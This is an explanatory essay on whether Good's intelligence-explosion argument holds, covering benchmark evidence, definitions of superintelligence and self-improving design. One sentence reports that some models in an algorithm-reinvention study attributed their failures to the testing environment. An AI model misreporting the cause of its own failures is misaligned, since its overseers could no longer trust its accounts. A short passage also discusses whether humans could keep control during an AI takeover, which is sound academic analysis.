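The Gödelian argument challenges Good's definition more than his reasoning. If Lucas were right, no machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires, because it couldn't see the truth of G. But Good's reasoning requires the machine to surpass people only at design, and engineers don't design computers by contemplating such statements. Chalmers points out that even if the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can imitate, as Penrose argues, people might build machines that use the same processes.

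An objection could defeat the argument only by identifying a limit on how well machines can do the work of designing better machines. Landgrebe and Smith come closest to identifying one, because research is often open-ended and its results are hard to foresee. However, much of the work of improving AI consists of writing programs and running experiments with measurable results, which is closer to the kind of task at which they agree computers can excel. They would have to show that the rest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, is both essential and beyond any machine.

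## What tests of current AI systems show about their intelligence

On the performance reading, a system is intelligent if it can do what intelligence enables people to do, whether or not it understands anything. Researchers can therefore test whether today's AI systems are intelligent in this sense. But a good test score is only evidence of an ability, because a system can sometimes score well without having that ability.

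### Three explanations of a good score

Suppose a model gets 90% on a physics exam. It may have memorised the answers from its training text. It may have a narrow skill that works on new problems only if they resemble those in the exam. Or it may have a general ability that also works on unfamiliar kinds of problems. These explanations predict different results on further tests.

| Explanation | Same questions | New questions of the same kind | A new kind of problem |
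|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Narrow skill | High score | High score | Low score |
| General ability | High score | High score | High score |

A test that distinguishes the three needs all of these columns. It also needs people to answer the same questions, since a model's score might drop only because the new questions are harder. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones, because companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests.

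*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, notes that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) than on the 2024 one, while AI models did worse. The newer exam was probably not harder, so the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

Another method, used in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), is to make a model unlearn a famous algorithm and then ask it to solve the problem that the algorithm solves. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, one small model tried a slower method and ran out of time. It then proposed always continuing from the nearest unvisited point, which is the main idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but described this as the same as Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. When models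 had no program to check their attempts, their answers became shorter from round to round, and some gave up or attributed their failures to the testing environment.

This test comes closer to measuring invention than an exam does, but the model could still draw on Prim's algorithm, which works in almost the same way. A person who invented Dijkstra's algorithm with that hint would deserve less credit than Dijkstra.

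### The three-party Turing test

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games in an online Turing test. Real people passed in 66% of games and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. Players judged one conversation at a time. Turing's own version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

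For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the system from a person, they would pick it 50% of the time. The results from 1,023 games were as follows.

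| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% |

Overall, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when it had a persona. The persona was a set of instructions to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, and mostly replies in fewer than five words. When GPT-4.5 had only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, the overall rate fell to 36%. The model was the same in both cases, so a poor result with one set of instructions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

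Turing's prediction set a lower standard, that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, since interrogators were right in 64% of its games. But ELIZA nearly met it too, with Prolific participants right in only 73% of its games. This was partly because some thought an AI system would not be so rude.

Memorised replies can't explain GPT-4.5's success, since the conversations were unscripted, but a narrow skill at small talk might. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The model's persona instructions even included not pretending to know much about the world, and interrogators who judged a witness human because it lacked knowledge were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than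 a real person in every game it won. They also conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence. The result is weak evidence for Good's argument, because a machine could chat like a teenager without being able to design anything.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules. They used four puzzles:

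- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
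- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" gave reasoning models up to 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, these failures began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to think less, although they were well below their limit on output length. Telling the models exactly how to solve the puzzle did not help.

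*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the design of Apple's experiment. Listing the moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for much more than 12 disks. Some models also stopped early, writing that this was to avoid a long answer. And Apple marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution.

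The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles in question, as well as the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But the main result still holds. The models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, they typically made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, which can't be explained by a model stopping early to save space.

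Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that a model can produce the right method without being able to carry it out step by step. The models may not have worked out the method themselves, because the program appears in many textbooks and on many websites.

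### Whether the collapse is a failure of reasoning

Occasional mistakes could produce the same collapse. A solver that gets each move right with probability p completes a puzzle of L moves with probability p^L. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8, and fewer than 1% with 9. The solver's skill stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right.

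Small random slips fit some of Apple's figures well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks and collapsed at 9. The same rate of slips would give a success rate of about 3% at 9 disks, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. Slips would also explain why instructions didn't help, since knowing the method doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on ten disks labelled in a random order, so that they could not copy a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and the decline matched the pattern expected if small random errors add up.

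Slips don't explain all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it slipped at a constant rate, the number of disks should not matter. It also solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but could not get past move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which would make the model's success with the disks partly a narrow skill. River Crossing gives a solver more moves to choose from at each step, but they point out that the search space for its 11-move solution is still vastly smaller than for the 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks.

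*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to tell two kinds of slip apart. Researchers give the model the best strategy and ask it to write down its next move and the resulting position. This shows whether it chose the wrong move or chose the right one but wrote down the wrong position. They can also show it only the current position and ask for a single move, so that its earlier work can't cause a mistake.

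Later models still become much less accurate when puzzles like these get hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which are much more capable than those in Apple's paper but no longer the newest. Accuracy was high on easy versions but often fell by more than 50% past a certain difficulty.

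They interpret a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching, and say that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. The calculation above shows that this doesn't follow, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, because the performance of a careful solver with a constant rate of slips would also collapse within a few added disks. People who can reason also make slips. For example, the paper's own worked solution to the Water Jug puzzle, which asks for exactly 4 litres, stops one pour short. The paper's finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence of narrow skill.

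Apple's researchers did not let the models use tools such as a programming environment, because they wanted to test reasoning rather than just get answers. They compare this to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The restriction is reasonable for studying what the model itself can do, but Good's argument concerns what a machine can achieve, and a machine that designs computers can use any software. Being unable to do a thousand-step calculation on paper does not make someone a worse engineer if they can write a reliable program to do it.

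### Scores for ten human abilities

Puzzles test only a small part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much broader test, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

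| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it talked to yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged". They say developers often hide a model's weakness by relying on one of its strengths. For example, a model can compensate for its lack of long-term memory by keeping a whole set of documents in view while it works. They say this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

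A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The total depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 90%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 45%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired.

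People grade these tests by hand, and different graders may reach different totals. The scores are also getting old. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but that index provides little evidence about abilities such as hearing or remembering yesterday's conversation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses AI scores from the table Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025.

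### The argument that AI has already reached the human level

Four months after that table appeared, *Nature* published a comment with a very different conclusion. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer their own question with yes, at least "by reasonable standards", a phrase that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Two of the four are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one is a linguist. Their argument is roughly this:

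1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. People recognize it in one another from increasingly demanding evidence, without any single decisive test.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current AI systems provide this evidence.
5. So current AI systems have general intelligence.

In a University of California summary of the argument, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say the best language models have reached the first two levels. They argue that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence, because few people ever reach it.

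For conversation, they cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. For the reasons above, this is weak evidence. The expert-level results are stronger evidence. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, so memorised answers can't easily explain a gold medal.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because the correlations among human abilities need not hold for machines. Anyone who can win an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. The same evidence can therefore justify a broader conclusion about a person than about a model.

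Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with the same gap would still be intelligent. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained above average. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) also quotes their complaint that each time AI succeeds at something, sceptics predict it will fail at the next thing. This is a fair criticism of anyone who invents a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. It applies less to Hendrycks and colleagues. Although they published their requirements together with the scores, they took the list of abilities from an existing theory of human intelligence, and anyone can grade later systems against the same list.

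Much of the disagreement is about whether "general intelligence" should require the full range of human abilities, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the answer. On the performance reading, it is enough that a system's successes come from a lasting ability to solve new problems. The best systems of 2026 meet that condition in mathematics, and probably in other areas where researchers can write new problems and check the answers.

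Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without human input and might arrive before or after AGI. Such a system would need to learn from its failed experiments over weeks or months, but it would not need to recognize a melody or pass for a teenager. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is therefore more relevant to Recursive AI than its total of 57%.

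## Whether machines can surpass humans

A machine can surpass humans in many ways, depending on the task and which humans it is compared with, and only some of them matter for Good's argument. Pocket calculators, for example, surpassed everyone at arithmetic in the 1970s, but no intelligence explosion followed.

### Which tasks and which humans

A claim that machines surpass humans can cover one task, most tasks or all tasks. The comparison can be with an average person, the best expert at each task, an organisation, or humanity as a whole, which makes twelve possible claims in total.

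Some ways of surpassing humans imply others. For example, a machine that beats the best expert at a task also beats the average person at it. But suppose a machine does better than 95% of the professionals in each of a thousand occupations. It would beat any given person in almost every occupation, because nobody masters more than a few, yet it would not be the best in any of them.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, takes this to mean far surpassing every human in every intellectual domain, so the machine would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry. The definition covers every domain but compares the machine only with individuals. Chalmers's AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent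 human, but it could still lose to specialists at some tasks.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a system could be far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
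- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is best at work that its members can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people do work that other animals can't.

Working faster is usually more useful than adding workers. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, and 200 of those days go to steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand people could share the other 800 days of work but would still need about 201 days. One person who thought and worked a thousand times faster would finish in a day if there were no experiments to wait for.

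Large groups also have trouble keeping track of their members' work. One commenter on the guide reports an unpublished count in which the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the organisation of science, while others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If either explanation is right, ten times as many minds would not necessarily make ten times as many discoveries.

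The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting an example from Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried the experiment. He says a dog with thousands of years to learn might play decent chess, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. He also points out that an old Intel 286 chip is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

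The chip is a poor comparison for a dog's brain. Engineers know that a 286 can run a speech recognition program, given enough time and memory, but nobody knows whether the dog's brain can do what chess requires. Walsh is probably right that a faster dog still couldn't play chess. But a speed superintelligence starts with human abilities, and people can already play chess, do physics and design computers. Someone who thought a thousand times faster could do a century's thinking in about five weeks. Speed may not add a missing ability, but that is a problem only if people lack an ability that the task requires.

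Whether a machine that only thinks faster than people surpasses human intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count, so by his definition a fast copy of an ordinary engineer would surpass people in output but not in intelligence. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so the fast engineer might still design a more intelligent machine.

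### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers argues that if people can make a machine as intelligent as they are, they can soon make a more intelligent one. In outline:

1. If people make human-level AI, they will make it by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to improve the method.
3. The improved method will produce AI+.
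4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after human-level AI.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since Chalmers notes that doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar problem, because once the copy is accurate, a more accurate one is no more intelligent. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. He also thinks brain copies would help researchers find an extendible method, since they could study the copies, modify them and run them faster.

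Walsh objects that learning algorithms are hard to improve. Their performance on a task often reaches a level that tuning cannot raise, and networks that got better at recognizing speech did not improve deep learning itself, which people had to do. But Chalmers's premise allows people to make the improvements, and the large gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 show that they can.

A better reason for doubt is that many systems learn by imitating people. Such systems can be easy to improve up to the human level but hard to improve beyond it, because they have no superhuman examples to imitate. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that language models learn from texts that record finished ideas but not the thinking that led to them.

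Systems that can check their own results, as AlphaGo Zero could, avoid this problem. A system is therefore most likely to get stuck near the human level in subjects where only humans can judge which answer is better.

### Brains and evolution

Brains have physical limits that computers don't share. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can go through billions of cycles. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimates that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Computers can also be as large as a building because they don't have to fit inside a skull.

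The brain makes up for its slow parts by using tens of billions of them at once, so these figures don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. Fox cites an estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the same as Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2023, though such estimates vary widely. The brain also needs only about 20 watts. The comparison suggests that computers surpass brains mainly because engineers can keep adding hardware, not because the brain is a poor design.

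Software has further advantages. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, but a trained program can be running on a second computer within minutes. Developers can also edit a program, test the result and go back to the old version if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain.

Evolution also gives little reason to think that human intelligence is a maximum. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants, and skill at physics has rarely done so. Larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous, so evolution may have stopped enlarging the human brain when a much larger one would still have been better at thinking.

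Bostrom goes further, suggesting that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*). In his view, humans fill this niche because they got there first. If intelligence rises slowly over evolutionary time, the first species intelligent enough to start such a civilization will be only just intelligent enough.

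The timing fits this only loosely. Modern humans existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, which is more than 10,000 generations and enough time for evolution to change a species. So humans may be somewhat above the minimum. But machines can surpass humans as long as humans are below the maximum, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first animals to build computers were also the best thinkers physics allows.

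Chalmers considers two ways to resist his conclusion. Humans might be at a peak, with no easy path to anything more intelligent, or people's ability to create intelligence might stop exactly at their own level. He finds neither very plausible. Fox considers a third possibility, that for every activity in which machines win, there is another in which people win, leaving the two about equal overall. He replies that this becomes harder to defend as machines win at more activities. It would also require the wins and losses to balance, with no obvious reason why they should.

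### Tasks that depend on being human

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty accept that a machine could have a higher total score than any person, but not that it would do better on every task. A system's abilities depend on its senses, means of action and experience as well as on how well it thinks. To have human vision, a machine would need sensors with the same sensitivity, resolution and response time as the eye. It could have human social experience only if other people treated it as a human, and many would have no reason to.

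Klainerman makes a related point about creativity. He thinks that hunger, pain, fear and desire shape human thought, and that cameras and mechanical limbs would not give a machine these experiences.

If they are right, a machine would probably never do some things as well as a person, such as writing honestly about its own childhood. But different experience does not always mean worse performance. A doctor can treat a disease she has never had, and a machine with records from millions of patients might predict pain better than someone who has felt it. People also lack experience that machines could have, such as seeing in infrared or playing millions of games of Go.

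Like the Gödelian argument, this objection counts against Good's definition but does little to weaken his reasoning. An engineer doesn't need to have been hungry to lay out a chip, and if some experience did matter for design, the machine could ask people about it.

### Whether the human level is special

Walsh also complains that people who predict a singularity treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He quotes Bostrom's claim from 2002 that human-level AI leads quickly to greater-than-human AI. Since people vary in intelligence, Walsh asks whether the machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest person ever. He adds that Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they thought, and he expects AI to show the same about human intelligence.

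Some advocates answer that humans are special because only they can build things that amplify their own intelligence. Walsh replies that people may or may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that starts an intelligence explosion, and that the advocates assume they are when they need to prove it.

Yampolskiy offers a different answer, based on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.) Human intelligence would then be special because it is universal. But universality doesn't distinguish the human level, because the processor in a washing machine is also universal, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent.

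If the human level is just one point on a long scale, as Walsh argues, progress need not suddenly speed up when machines reach it, but there is also no reason for them to stop there. Walsh agrees that machines can surpass people, and predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away. He rejects only the runaway growth that some expect to follow.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that no machine could understand something that people are incapable of understanding. As he explains to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, his reasoning is roughly this:

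1. The brain can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. If someone builds a machine with more speed or memory, people can use the same technology to extend their own thinking.
3. If understanding something took a special piece of hardware, that hardware could only be another computer, and people could add it to their brains.
4. So people and machines can understand the same things.

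*david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch compares believing in a realm that only superhumans could explain to believing in the supernatural. He doesn't consider chimpanzees a counterexample, because he thinks they lack the program for creating explanations. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install one.

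*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) supports the first step. People master programming languages and other systems that can express every possible computation, which they provably could not do if their minds were less powerful than those systems. If the Church–Turing thesis is correct, no system can express more computations than these can.

However, this concerns what a person could do with unlimited time and memory. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites work that models human computation in practice as much more limited. A person who carried out one step every second for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, roughly what one ordinary processor core does in a second.

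Carrying out the steps is also different from understanding them. A commenter in the online discussion says that with endless paper he could compute an enormous value of a mathematical function without understanding the result. Another says that as a small child he could have learnt the rules of logic, but not why anyone would use them. An adult might be in a similar position with an explanation that a machine can take in as a whole, able to check each line but never to keep enough of it in mind to see why it works.

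Deutsch's solution is for people to keep up with machines by adding memory and speed to their brains, and this may well work. But Chalmers sets the human baseline at current human standards and counts people with artificial parts in their cognitive systems as artificial. A person who kept up this way would be an example of AI+ under his definitions. Deutsch's argument is therefore compatible with machines surpassing people as they are now.

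Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says that, apart from people with brain defects, they could if they acquired the right knowledge and culture, just as his own relatives learnt new languages when they had to emigrate. This may be true, but people with the same potential can still differ this much in what they achieve, and so can a person and a machine.

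*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that human intelligence is not universal in any useful sense, because people are general only within domains accessible to humans. If so, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is possible. If Deutsch is right that human intelligence is universal, a machine could still surpass people through speed and numbers. It would hardly matter to an engineering firm whether a rival's design was beyond its understanding or just a thousand years ahead.

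### Intelligence and techne

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the pencil adds to Einstein's techne, his ability to solve problems with tools, but not to his intelligence. Institutions add to techne too. A surgeon relies on drugs, scanners and colleagues, and without them could do little more for a patient than a healer could 2,000 years ago.

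Good's machine would have to compete with people who have computers, libraries and teams. To surpass them, it would have to exceed human techne, meaning accumulated tools and practical knowledge, as well as human intelligence. A machine could be more intelligent than any engineer and still design worse chips than a company with forty years of notes on past mistakes.

Jebari and Lundborg argue that a sudden takeover is less likely because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. A machine whose techne was rising would pass the worst-equipped people long before the best-equipped, so they expect a prolonged transition in which human organisations could keep control.

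How long it takes also depends on how fast the machine improves, and a machine can cross a wide range quickly. Machines can also take over much of human techne, because they can read the same papers and use the same software, and people have good reasons to give them access. They can't so easily copy knowledge that nobody has written down, or a laboratory with permission to handle dangerous materials. Jebari and Lundborg give a good reason to compare machines with organisations, but not to think that machines will fail to surpass them.

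### Test results up to October 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People have solved every game. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

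In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that shows the model the game and sends the model's moves back to it. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has in view as it works.

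The lower score is better for comparing models, and it leaves a clear gap between Astra and people. The higher score better reflects what Astra can do with good tools, so much of the gap was in techne. Good's argument allows a machine to use tools. But people can solve all the games, so even a perfect score would only show that Astra had matched them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the set came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores come from different sets, but the corrections can't explain most of the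 rise. If errors were as common in Tier 4 as in FrontierMath overall, a perfect solver would still have scored more than half on the old version.

Each problem in such a set has at least one person who knows how to solve it, but probably nobody could solve them all. The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. The benchmark also excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low early scores. A model that does well on either test has surpassed every individual in breadth, but not necessarily the best specialist in any subject.

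Unsolved problems are a harder test because no specialist has the answer. Klainerman writes that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Up to 10,000 AI agents had reportedly worked on it together. Klainerman also describes OpenAI's release, on 6 October, of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts on other mathematical questions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Klainerman thinks that many of the results are correct.

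If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, machines have outperformed all of humanity at one task, since mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to find a proof. The machines did this largely through what Bostrom calls the collective form of superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together, and they used a great deal of computing power.

Klainerman denies that this makes machines better mathematicians than people. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has shown it can do work like Abel's but not like Galois's. But Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions.

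Nobody has a good test for the ability to invent a theory like Galois's, so it is hard to know how far behind machines are. Very few mathematicians have invented such a theory either, so the fact that machines haven't is a reason to deny that they surpass the best mathematicians, but not that they surpass most of them. Deutsch says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that he would be convinced a model had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen that problem.

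People are probably also still better than machines at physical work in unfamiliar places, such as cooking in someone else's kitchen. Some of this advantage comes from having better hands, not from intelligence, but much of it depends on perception, which Fox gives as an example of something people do better than machines.

| Compared with | One task | Most tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person | Yes, at many tasks | Plausible for written work, but not for physical work | No |
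| The best expert at each task | Yes, for example at chess and Go | Not shown | No |
| An organisation | Yes at Go, where AlphaGo beat a team of five top professionals in 2017 | Not shown | No |
| Humanity as a whole | Yes in mathematics, if the new proofs hold up | Not shown | No |

The evidence therefore supports the claim that machines can surpass even the strongest human competition at particular tasks, but not Good's version, in which one machine far surpasses the best expert at everything. His argument requires only a machine that is better at designing AI than the organisations that now build it.

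## Whether a machine can design a better machine

Computers have helped people design better computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion. Intel's engineers use computers to simulate and lay out new chips, which then go into the computers they use to design the next generation. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence for this reason. Naam adds that Intel's percentage growth has slowed as the company has got bigger. But Good was thinking of machines that do the designing themselves.

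### Three kinds of design capacity

A machine that "can design better machines" might have any of three abilities:

- assistance, which means helping people build a better system;
- unaided design, which means designing, without people, a system more intelligent than itself;
- repeatable design, which means designing, without people, a system that is also a better designer than itself.

Intel's computers help with design, but the people using them still set the pace. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, even infinitely fast machines can make each round of design at most ten times faster.

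Unaided design removes that limit, but it can stop after one generation. Suppose a machine designs an artificial physicist that knows nothing about computing and can't learn it. The physicist may be more intelligent than its designer by most standards, but it will never design a successor. The designer could build other machines, but its own skill would stay the same, so the best machine it could build would be no better. Chalmers mentions this as one way his proportionality thesis could fail, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

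An explosion therefore requires each new machine to be able to design a better one. The fourth assumption, as stated, covers only a machine's ability to design without human help. Good seems to fill the gap by assuming that a better machine is better at every intellectual activity, including design.

### The inference and its hidden conditions

Good's reason for expecting unaided design is a comparison between the machine and the people who built it. In full, Chalmers's version of it comes to this:

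1. The machine is better than humans at designing machines.
2. So it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design.
3. Humans designed this machine.
4. So this machine is no more intelligent than the best machine that humans can design.
5. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

Step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4, but step 2 does not follow from step 1. An architect who works twice as fast as her rivals and makes half as many mistakes is a better architect, but her best building may be no better than theirs. The argument works only if a machine's best design is better than the best human one.

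The word "can" must also mean the same thing in steps 2 and 4. What people can design depends on what they have to work with, so the comparison assumes that the machine has the same resources:

- Time: a machine might outdo its makers over three years but not over three weeks.
- Equipment: developers find out whether a new kind of model works by training one, which may take a large data centre. A machine without a data centre can only guess.
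- Data: the makers have their training data and their records of past experiments, including failures that they never published.

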